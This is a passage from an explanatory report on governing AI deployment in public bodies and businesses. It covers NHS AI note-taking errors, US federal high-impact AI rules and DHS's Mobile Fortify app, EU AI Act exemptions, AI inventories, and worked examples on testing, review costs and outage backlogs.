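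Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* describes a similar lack of capacity and concludes that buyers should not have to do this testing. A school that buys toys doesn't test the paint, because standards and independent certification already cover it. The article argues that governments should provide the same for AI, because public buyers left to write their own tests will end up accepting the industry's.

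This argument is persuasive for anything that is the same for every buyer, such as how a product stores data or whether it shows one customer's files to another. It would be wasteful for every council to check these separately. But the article concedes that AI differs from paint, which can be shown to be safe without knowing which toy it will cover, because the risks of AI depend on how it is used. A hospital could not have learned from a certificate which threshold to set for its own patients.

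A local test can be small if the buyer chooses the cases well. Two people in the housing office could repeat the integrator's offline tests on the previous year's files, with the same settings staff will have. They would again set the threshold for omissions in advance.

The choice of files affects how much the test can show. If one file in five contains a medical letter, fifty files picked at random will include about ten. Even if the summariser mentions all ten letters, its true rate of omission could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence used in the rule of three. If all fifty files contained a letter and the summariser mentioned every one, that limit would fall to about 6%. The office should choose the difficult files deliberately, and keep a separate random sample to see how the tool does on ordinary ones.

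### AI note-taking in the NHS

AI note-taking tools, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and draft a summary for the patient's record. In April 2025 NHS England, which leads the health service in England, promoted their benefits and set minimum standards. In June it warned that tools that did not meet those standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", in a letter quoted by Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*.

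The letter told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not comply, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*. It cited clinical safety, data protection and financial risks. SSLMCs, a group representing family doctors, told its members that any tool that summarised consultations had to be registered as a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class, and needed a clinical safety assessment before use. Suppliers were approaching doctors directly, and many had not shown that they met the requirements (Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026)).

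NHS England then tried to make a proper purchase easier. In January 2026 it published a registry of 19 suppliers and said the tools could save two or three minutes per consultation (NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026)). The supporting evaluation covered more than 17,000 patient encounters and found clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, while appointments were 8.2% shorter. The figures don't show how often notes were wrong. Suppliers on the registry certify themselves, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* leaves all assurance and decisions to the local organisation. The registry saves a practice some searching, but the practice still has to test the tool itself.

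In July 2026 the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, relaxed the position on which tools count as medical devices. Tools intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review do not count, but tools that support diagnosis or treatment, or that act automatically, still do. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, asks NHS organisations to secure contract rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including the supplier's updates to the AI model. These rights go further than M-25-22's advice to consider asking for notice, and a practice can cite the letter when a supplier resists.

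The Royal College of Physicians objected to the change, arguing that a summary involves a judgement about what matters, which can influence a diagnosis even if the maker calls the product administrative. It also expected individual clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for errors. techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) replied that most of these tools only help with documentation, and that NHS buyers can still require device status. TORTUS's *How to buy AVT* (2026) warned that the change opens the market to less regulated products, such as those bundled with patient-record systems. TORTUS sells a competing tool, but bundling would bring AI into practices through a contract they already have.

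The physicians have the better argument about what a summary does, since the next doctor may read nothing else. But Class 1 status may not have given patients much protection, because makers of Class 1 devices largely declare their own compliance.

A month later Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, warned of errors in patients' records. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several cases. One tool dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so a patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, and a third recorded that the doctor had advised continuing Prozac, when the doctor had not. Patients were often the ones who noticed the errors. The health service in England uses 27 tools, so a handful of cases cannot show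 how often each one makes mistakes, and the warning would not have included errors that patients failed to notice.

Tim Cooper, a family doctor and a clinical director at Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the notes critically, not regulation. Training should help, and a doctor who was in the room can compare the note with her memory, which a caseworker reading a summary of an unfamiliar file cannot do. But a busy doctor may still overlook a missing word in a fluent note. The argument also suits a supplier, because it makes the user responsible for catching the product's mistakes.

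Some doctors doubt that the time saved justifies using these tools. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, accept the NHS figures but argue that doctors do some of their clinical thinking while writing the note. Gooch has stopped using his tool. If they are right, a practice could lose some of that thinking even when every note is accurate, and neither a time study nor a count of errors would detect the loss.

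Errors are easier to test for. With patients' consent, a practice could record a hundred consultations during a trial and have a clinician check each note against its recording, especially drug names, follow-up instructions, and words such as "no" and "null". The practice would need to repeat a smaller version of the test whenever the supplier changed the model, so it should ask before the trial how it will hear about such changes.

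## Deciding whether a system may go into use

A test on local files shows roughly how often a tool fails. Before staff rely on the tool, the deployer should decide whether that failure rate is acceptable, for which work, and who will answer for the consequences. The deployer should write the decision down so that others can check it later.

### What an authorisation contains

An *authorisation* is a written decision that an organisation may use a particular system for a particular purpose. If the housing office tests its summariser on fifty files that each contain a medical letter, and the tool misses one of the letters, the authorisation might look like this.

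| Part | What the office writes |
|---|---|
| Use | Reminding a caseworker of a file before a phone call; not for letters or decisions |
| Evidence | Test of version 4.2 in March: the tool mentioned 49 of 50 medical letters |
| Remaining risk | The tool may miss up to 9% of such letters; the tenant can usually mention the illness on the phone |
| Decider | The head of appeals, by name |
| Conditions | "Copy to letter" button off; a caseworker checks 20 summaries a month; use stops if two letters are missing |
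| Expiry | 30 September, or earlier if the model or the purpose changes |

The summariser's one miss in fifty suggests a failure rate of 2%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 9%, and the person deciding whether to use it should see the higher figure. She also needs to know how well the office does without the tool, because caseworkers who skim a long file before a call miss letters too. If they miss one in ten, the summariser may be an improvement.

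The person who decides whether a system may go into use needs the power to refuse it, and should be the one who answers for wrong decisions on appeals. A project manager who has promised savings is a poor choice. The person deciding should hear from somebody who had no part in choosing the tool, and can always approve a narrower use or ask for another fifty files.

An authorisation, like a permission to read data, should lapse on its expiry date unless somebody signs it again. The first period should be short so that the office can still refuse a renewal.

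Many organisations already have a security approval, which covers risks such as an intruder getting into the system. Staff can easily mistake this approval for permission to use the system for anything.

### A deadline for US agencies

The US government has tried to apply this kind of check to hundreds of AI uses at once, many of them already running. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave federal agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to bring their riskiest uses up to a minimum standard or stop them. Vought issued the memo, known as M-25-21, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It is the companion to the purchasing rules in M-25-22.

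It applies to *high-impact* uses, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For these, agencies must follow seven practices:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the system in use
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
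- give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

The impact assessment comes closest to an authorisation. It covers the purpose, the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The person who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs.

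The memo sets no expiry date for that signature, but it calls for reassessment after a "significant modification", which includes a significant change of purpose.

Agencies can avoid the practices in two ways without changing a system's label. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The same officer can waive a practice after a written risk assessment if following the practice would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver on the second ground is easier to justify when people already depend on a system, because more work would stop without it, even though a flaw in it would also do more damage.

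The Biden administration had required similar practices in March 2024, with a deadline of 1 December 2024 and a process for requesting extensions, as Biometric Update's *Federal departments agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* reported. The new memo replaced those rules and gave agencies a deadline 16 months after the old one.

### What agencies did by April 2026

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They classed about 12%, or well over 400, as high-impact. Another 110 were of a kind OMB presumes to be high-impact, but agencies decided they were not. The total includes planned, pilot and retired uses, so not all the high-impact ones had to comply. It excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

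After the deadline, a reporter questioned 28 agencies and got very uneven answers. The table draws on FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reported full compliance | Labor, with one high-impact use; Veterans Affairs, with 90 in operation |
| Reported progress, with gaps | NASA had not finished an independent review; State gave no information on appeals |
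| Stopped or moved back | Veterans Affairs retired four uses or returned them to pre-deployment; Labor paused or ended any that fell short |
| Relabelled as not high-impact | Energy, two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge; the Environmental Protection Agency, a records system |
| Waived a practice | Energy, the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos |
| Posted no update | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation |

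The deadline had some effect, since several agencies withdrew uses that did not meet the standard. But compliance here is self-reported. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, agencies answer mostly multiple-choice questions, such as whether they have completed an impact assessment, and a "yes" does not show what the assessment found.

Having good procedures did not guarantee that an agency would answer on time. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* had reported the previous autumn that the Transportation Department had a committee of experts to advise on high-impact uses and a mandatory system to track them. The department still posted no update. Homeland Security had a better excuse, since it had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution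 told FedScoop that agencies had known the date was coming.

Agencies granted waivers far less often than they labelled uses as not high-impact, and the rules give them a reason to prefer the label. Both require a written justification and a public summary. However, a waiver lifts only the practices it names and must be certified again every year, while the label lifts all seven required practices until somebody reopens the question. Some relabelling was probably right. For example, a general office assistant such as Copilot is not usually the basis for a decision about anyone's rights, although an employee could use it that way.

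### The meaning of "principal basis"

An agency's obligation to do any of this work depends mainly on whether a system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including face recognition in law enforcement and decisions on access to public housing. An agency official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing that the output is not a principal basis. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher who analysed the 2025 inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies had used this argument, and called the definition "extremely narrow".

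In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that it had determined were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that gives officers who arrest and deport people addresses extracted from criminal records and warrants. DHS argued that the output is "limited to normalized address data" and is not a principal basis for any decision with a significant effect. Officers review the leads before they act. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* objected that the tool helps ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, decide which neighbourhoods to raid.

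In the OMB memo, Vought wrote that an AI use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and that risk can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls the department's reliance on human review a fallacy. However, a footnote in the memo leaves room for that reliance, because AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the result.

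Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That is much easier to judge, but it would also cover the search box an officer used to find the file. A better test might be whether officers notice when the output is wrong. In a training exercise, an agency could give reviewers leads that include some false addresses and count how many of the false ones they reject. If they catch nearly all of them, they are relying on their own judgement, but if they accept most of them, the output is the basis for the decision, regardless of the official procedure.

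The summariser would be just as hard to classify if a federal agency used it. OMB counts summarising a long report among the routine uses that agencies can report collectively, but it presumes that using AI to decide on access to public housing is high-impact. The summariser could belong in either group, depending on whether the caseworker also reads the file.

A better definition might not be enough. In 2024, under earlier rules that were worded differently, DHS first classed 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended at about 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. An agency that wants to use a system has an interest in how it is classified, so someone outside the agency should check at least a sample of its classifications.

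### Mobile Fortify

ICE put a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify into use on 20 May 2025, nearly seven weeks after OMB issued the memo. An agent uses a phone to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which compare them with existing records and return possible matches with biographical details. The Japanese company NEC supplies the matching technology, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported. The databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

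DHS classed the app as high-impact. In DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for January 2026, eight months after agents had started using the app, ICE listed its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process as "in progress". ICE wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the assessment. The app did have an authority to operate, which is a security approval, but Vought had specified that accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate process.

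ICE may not have broken the rule at that point. Under the memo, agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy a high-impact use, but they also had until April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. The memo covers both new and existing systems, so an agency could argue that the one-year grace period applied to tools it launched in the meantime. OMB could have ruled out that argument by giving the extra time only to systems already in use.

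DHS defends the app by pointing to its speed and to existing safeguards. In the inventory, DHS explains that agents in the field often have little information, and that the app helps them identify people faster for enforcement, investigations and the protection of victims. ICE adds that it did not train, test or evaluate the matching models, because CBP owns and runs them. In May 2025, CBP and ICE officers concluded that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", according to a document quoted in a letter to DHS from the privacy organisation EPIC, the ACLU, Amnesty International USA and others (EPIC, 2025).

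ICE uses the software for a different purpose from the other agency, so testing it again would not be wasteful duplication. The change in purpose can greatly affect the chance of a false match. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in ten billion comparisons. If it compares a traveller with the 300 passengers on a flight, the chance of a false match is three in a hundred million. If it searches 1.2 billion images for someone who is not among them, the chance is about 11%. The real error rate may be higher or lower, and a search may cover only some of the images. Poor light and an unwilling subject would make errors more likely in the street than at an airport desk.

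The privacy documents have a similar gap. EPIC points out that one assessment the officers relied on covers people whom ICE is investigating or may deport, whereas agents can scan anyone they meet. DHS planned to keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. According to the letter, CBP checks identity documents when a match is in doubt, while ICE agents can apparently treat a match as conclusive. Its signatories wanted ICE to stop using face recognition in the field altogether and said the practice would be just as disturbing with perfect accuracy. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* describes a bill to limit the app to ports of entry and adds that the department deployed the app while it was still in beta testing.

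The deadline passed without a public update from DHS, and the app stayed in use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that by 12 June the department had changed its answer on monitoring to "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no monitoring results or error rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether ICE met the standard by April or should have stopped using the app.

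Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE's plan could give more than a thousand agencies a face recognition app that checks a person's immigration status. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, found that some local police already had access to ICE's technology. An authorisation that limited use to ICE agents would have required a new decision before a local officer could scan anyone.

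### Later updates and audits

In the summer of 2026, DHS filled in most of the missing answers in its AI inventory but also removed some information. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes a CBP identity tool for travellers that DHS stopped classifying as high-impact without giving a reason. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025. DHS deleted its earlier answers about risk for both tools. OMB requires those answers only for high-impact uses in full operation, so an agency that changes either label no longer has to provide them.

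The update also disclosed that ICE had been using a high-impact translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. DHS raised a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screening tool to high-impact status. ICE retired a system that had scored how likely people were to abscond since 2019, and another that screened job applications. The deadline may have prompted ICE to retire them, or they may have been of little use.

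Auditors have mostly checked whether the paperwork exists. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) AI inventory contained the required information. EconoTimes notes that this finding did not establish whether any system was accurate, and that the department's inspector general had earlier found 66 uses missing from the public list without a formal justification. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. This is compatible with GAO's finding, because an agency can fill in every field and still reveal very little.

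An audit of a working system can find problems that multiple-choice answers in an inventory would not reveal. In September 2026 the DHS inspector general reported that a supplier of TSA's identity checkpoints could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the agency knowing (Kimery, 2026, *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*). OMB could get more from its inventory by choosing a few dozen high-impact entries at random each year and having outsiders compare the answers with the documents and the running system.

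In October 2026, DHS updated its policy to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). An emergency might justify an exception, but a prohibition that one official can lift gives the public little protection unless that official has to publish the reasons.

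### The EU's high-risk duties and its exemption for older systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also binds private companies. It lists *high-risk* uses in areas such as hiring, credit, education, public benefits, policing and migration. Whoever puts such a system on the market, usually the integrator, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, give deployers instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the company must also complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets these requirements. For most of the listed uses, the company does it itself.

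Deployers must also follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Public bodies, and some private ones, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Of these duties, this assessment would be the most similar to the housing office's authorisation.

The Act has its own version of the "principal basis" argument. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The supplier of the summariser could try this argument, but it would fail if the tool profiled individual tenants, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk.

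Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Supporters of a delay argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

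The postponement matters more because Article 111 applies the duties to a high-risk system already on the market at a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment tied the cut-off to the new starting dates, which would extend the exemption to systems launched during the delay. A supplier hoping to rely on this exemption should check the adopted wording. Under the original Act, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

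There are fair reasons to exempt older systems. Their makers followed the law at the time, and sudden new duties could force hospitals or employers to drop tools that work well. But the exemption protects the systems that people have had the longest to come to depend on. It also gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that might be significant enough to end the exemption.

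If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change in design, most exemptions for products built on language models will probably end within a year or two, because integrators replace models often. If it doesn't, a product could stay exempt for years while its behaviour changes completely. M-25-21 avoids this problem by covering existing systems, but it has no outside enforcement and creates no rights for the public.

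### What a delay costs

A review before launch has a cost, because people go without the tool in the meantime. Suppose a tool brings 10 units of benefit a month, so a three-month review forgoes 30 units. There is a 10% chance that the tool has a serious flaw, which would do 50 units of harm a month, and the review would catch 70% of such flaws. If *T* is the number of months the harm would continue before the organisation had removed the tool, the review avoids on average

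0.10 × 0.70 × 50 × *T* = 3.5*T* units of harm.

The review costs 30 units. It avoids 14 units if removal takes four months and 42 if removal takes twelve, so it is worth doing only if removal would take more than about eight and a half months. The case for reviewing first therefore gets stronger as removal gets harder, even when the tool and the flaw stay the same.

A shorter review may be better than either choice. Suppose two weeks of testing would cost about 5 units and catch 40% of serious flaws.

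| | Removal takes 4 months | Removal takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month review | 14 − 30 = −16 | 42 − 30 = +12 |
| Two-week review | 8 − 5 = +3 | 24 − 5 = +19 |

The short review gives the better result in both columns. The long review's extra ten or eleven weeks mean a loss of 25 units and catch another 30% of flaws, so they are worthwhile only if removal would take more than about 17 months. The long review could come out ahead with other numbers, but testers usually find the most obvious faults in the first days. An organisation that can't spend three months on a review should still do the two-week one.

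Nobody knows these numbers well, and the errors probably don't cancel out. The team that wants the tool will estimate its benefit and has little reason to dwell on how long removal would take. That time includes noticing the harm, agreeing on its cause and finding another way to do the work. The calculation also adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people. The office saves time while a tenant may lose a flat, and the average can look good even when it includes a harm that no one should impose for the sake of convenience.

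Putting a system into use quickly can be the responsible choice. If the existing process is bad, its mistakes continue to affect people throughout the review. A hospital that delays a good warning system may lose patients whom the system would have saved, and nobody will know which patients they were. Some faults also appear only in use, so a longer review may add little. The argument for moving quickly is strongest when the organisation can switch the system off within a day and would actually do so.

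Waiting also allows tests that become impossible once people depend on a system, an advantage the formula leaves out. One example is the parallel run of two sepsis models that Wong and colleagues would have preferred. A review before launch can compare the tool with work done without it, which may no longer exist a year later.

### Approval modelled on medicines

Some people would have a regulator, rather than developers and deployers, decide whether an AI system may go into use, as most countries do with medicines. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective for a stated use. The company has to supply the evidence, usually from trials that begin with a few people and grow. The FDA also approves the label and can order further studies after the drug goes on sale.

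Such a system for AI would correct several of the faults in the American deadline. The supplier would bear the burden of proof, an outside body would judge the evidence, and no product could go into use without an assessment. Mobile Fortify could not have spent eight months in the field with its testing "in progress". Proposals to approve advanced models before release would apply this idea to the developer, but approving an AI product for a specific use would be closer to how medicines are approved.

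The comparison with drugs is limited because every tablet of a drug has the same composition, whereas an integrator may change its product every month, and the product's results depend on local records and habits. Requiring a new approval for every update would also delay security fixes. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that contain AI by letting a maker get a plan for specified future changes approved in advance, then make those changes without applying again. This works for retraining on new data within set limits, but less well when a supplier replaces the whole model.

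Approval also controls use less than it seems to. American doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for conditions it wasn't approved to treat, and they often do. Similarly, caseworkers could use an approved summariser for decision letters, so the office would still need its own authorisation.

Critics also argue that regulators are too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product but seldom notices the harm from a delay. They also worry about the volume of work. Reviewing 400 high-impact uses at three months each would take one specialist 100 years. A government could afford to hire a hundred specialists for a year to review its own agencies' uses, but not to review every business that adds AI to a form.

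Outside approval makes most sense for products that many organisations use in much the same way, that can do severe harm, and that are slow to remove. Sepsis models and police face recognition would qualify, but a tool for meeting notes would not. Before Epic launched its first sepsis model, a regulator would probably have asked how many of its warnings came before a doctor had acted. The Michigan researchers asked this only after hundreds of hospitals were using the model.

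## Finding out what is in use and how much depends on it

An organisation can authorise only the systems it knows about. By the time somebody asks for a list, staff may have been using a tool for a year on a trial that never ended, or a supplier may have switched on a feature that no one reviewed. The organisation needs an *inventory*, a list of the AI systems in use and the work people do with them. It also needs to know which systems it could manage without.

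### Six places to look

No single record shows all the AI use in an organisation, so a search has to combine several.

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network records | Visits from office computers to known AI services | Personal phones; AI inside software the office already uses |
| Invoices, card statements and expense claims | Subscriptions, API charges, upgrades to an AI tier | Free accounts and trials |
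| Sign-in and connection settings | Tools that staff have linked to office accounts | Tools that staff use by copying and pasting |
| Code searches | AI libraries, API addresses and keys in the organisation's own programs | Products bought from others |
| Questions to suppliers | AI features in existing products, and the models behind them | Anything a supplier doesn't know or won't tell |
| Staff survey | What people use the tools for | Whatever people would rather not admit |

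Network records can show that forty people opened a chatbot last month, but usually not what they pasted into it. They also reveal little about AI features in existing software. When a caseworker presses "Summarise", her computer contacts the same integrator's address it contacts whenever she opens a file. Only the integrator can explain what happens next, so the office should question all its software suppliers, including those that don't advertise AI. It can ask each one which features use AI, whose model they run on, whether they are on by default, and when they last changed.

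Libraries are easy to find in code because programs normally list them in a file, but models are harder to find. Ma and colleagues collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, and only 2,008 stated which models they used. Many of these applications are probably hobby projects, and commercial suppliers may keep better records, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a supplier has a complete list. The inventory should include any model names that the search finds written into the office's own programs, because those programs may fail when the developer retires the model.

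The inventory should have one line for each use, with enough detail for a reviewer to know where to begin, such as "drafts replies to complaints, using tenants' names, with no check before sending" rather than "Chatbot, 40 users". Each line also needs an owner and the date and scope of the last assessment, so that a reader can see how much the use has changed since then.

### Unapproved use

Finding cases of unapproved use is easier than measuring how common it is. NHS England's warning about note-taking tools, for example, can't be used to estimate what share of staff in an ordinary office use unapproved tools. Many of the published percentages come from companies that sell software to detect such use, and any survey depends on people admitting that they broke a rule.

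An office will learn more by asking its own staff, if it promises not to punish anyone for what they report and keeps that promise. It helps to ask about work instead of rules, with questions such as "Which of your tasks would take longer tomorrow if you had no AI tool?" The answers also show what staff need. If half a team pastes letters into a private chatbot to translate them, they will keep doing so unless the office provides a safe way to translate letters.

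Where people are too nervous to answer openly, the office can use *randomised response*, a survey method in which nobody's answer reveals what that person did. Each employee privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. If *y* is the share of people who answer "yes", the share who use unapproved tools is about

2*y* − 1.

Suppose 130 of 200 employees answer "yes". About 100 of them will have tossed heads, which leaves about 30 honest admissions among the other 100 people, or 30%. The coin adds so much noise that the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%, and the method is useless in a team of ten. It also doesn't show which tools people use. But it would show a manager who believed nobody used such tools that some employees do.

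The office can also estimate how many tools it has failed to find, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the network records reveal 24 tools and the staff survey reveals 20, and 12 tools are on both lists. The survey found half of the tools in the network records (12 of 24). If it also found about half of all the tools in use, there must be around 40:

24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

The two lists together contain 32 different tools, so about eight are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because a popular tool is more likely to turn up on both lists than one that a single employee uses on her phone. The estimate is still useful for deciding whether to keep searching.

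### Undeclared consumers

Even a complete list of tools can leave out what happens to their output. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls systems that silently use a model's output as their own input *undeclared consumers*. This happens easily when a model writes its predictions to a file or a log and an engineer with a deadline has her program read them. The people who run the model don't know about her program, so they can't tell what a change to the model will break.

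Even improving a model can harm the programs that depend on it. If the model's estimates have always been 10% too high, the engineer may have adjusted her program to subtract 10%, so correcting the model would make her results 10% too low. Sculley and colleagues call hidden links of this kind "expensive at best and dangerous at worst", and point out that they can make any change to a model much more expensive.

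They were writing about models that mostly produced numbers for other programs. A language model's output is even easier to reuse, because anyone who can read it can copy it. Suppose the housing office saves its summaries in the case files. A colleague in the planning department builds a spreadsheet that counts how many summaries contain the words "medical evidence", and uses the count to forecast how many adapted flats the city will need. The integrator then changes the model, and the new one writes "health documents" instead. The count falls almost to zero, and the city plans fewer adapted flats. No program has crashed, and the administrator who accepted the update doesn't know the spreadsheet exists.

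The summariser can also end up using its own output, because if it reads the whole case file, it reads its earlier summaries too. A wrong date in the first summary is then repeated in a later one, which seems to confirm it.

Such consumers are hard to find afterwards, so Sculley and colleagues recommend guarding against them in the design, for example by restricting access. The office can issue a separate key for each program that reads the output, and only to a named owner. The logs then show who is reading the output, so the office knows whom to warn before changing it. For text that people copy by hand, a short label with the tool's name and version at least makes the copies searchable. An office with neither keys nor labels can stop the output for an hour at a quiet time and see who complains, though this would miss a report that somebody runs once a month.

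### Measuring dependence

Four questions show how much depends on each use in the inventory: what stops without the system, how soon that causes harm, who can do the work by hand, and how long a replacement would take. The table gives invented answers for three tools.

| | Meeting notes | Housing summariser | Insurance claims system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Nothing; somebody types the notes | Appeals slow down | Seven claims in ten |
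| When it hurts | After weeks, if at all | After two days | On the first day |
| Who can do it by hand | Anyone at the meeting | Caseworkers who joined before the tool | 12 people, 270 claims a day |
| Time to replace it | A day | Two months | Six months |

An organisation depends on an AI system when the work can't wait for a replacement and too few people can do it by hand in the meantime. The summariser and the claims system meet this test, but the meeting tool doesn't, however popular it is. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to dependence. A tool that two people use to prepare the monthly payroll may matter more than a chatbot with a thousand users.

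Managers tend to know the staffing figures but not whether the staff could do the work without the tool, so the office should have one team work without it for half a day. The team should write down what it could not do, what took longer, and whom it had to ask. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries similarly to study knowledge workers who lost access to language models. The half-day should include a busy period, since almost any team can cope when work is light.

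People sometimes depend on a tool less than they expect. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work in the short period it covered. The less experienced programmers even did better. But ChatGPT was only a few months old then, and no company had yet reduced its staff because of it. We can learn little from this result about an office that has used an AI system for three years and let most of its specialists go.

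### A claims office without its system

Suppose an insurer's claims office used to process 900 claims a day with 40 people and now processes the same number with 12 people and an AI system. Each person can handle 22.5 claims a day by hand (900/40), so without the system the 12 people can handle only 270 a day. Each day of an outage therefore adds 630 claims to the backlog.

backlog = (claims arriving per day − claims handled by hand per day) × days of outage

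After a three-day outage, 1,890 claims are waiting. When the system returns, the office can process 990 claims a day, but 900 new ones still arrive each day, so the backlog shrinks by only 90 a day and takes 21 days to clear.

| Outage | Backlog | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 630 | 7 |
| 3 days | 1,890 | 21 |
| 10 days | 6,300 | 70 |

Each day of outage takes a week to make up. The supplier would record three days of downtime, but the office would be behind for more than three weeks.

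The order in which staff handle claims makes a large difference to customers. If they always take the oldest claim first, nobody waits much more than two extra days. If they take new claims first, to keep that day's figures looking normal, some older claims wait three weeks. During the outage itself, the office should use its 270 places for claims that can't wait, such as one from a family whose house has burned down. It can identify these quickly only if it has decided in advance what counts as urgent and can sort claims without the AI system.

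The office could double its spare capacity to 180 a day, for instance through overtime, which would cut the recovery from 21 days to ten and a half. Alternatively, keeping three more people who can work by hand would reduce the backlog to about 1,690 and the recovery to about 19 days, but would cost three salaries all year. Overtime is better value for a short outage. It wouldn't be enough for a long one, because the backlog would still grow by 630 every day until the outage ended.

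These figures assume that the 12 people still work as fast as the original 40 did. If two of them have never processed a claim by hand and contribute nothing, the three-day backlog grows from 1,890 to 2,025. The increase is fairly small because most of the shortfall comes from the 28 people who have left. The greater danger is that staff who are out of practice make more mistakes, and a wrongly refused claim does not show up in the backlog.

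### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

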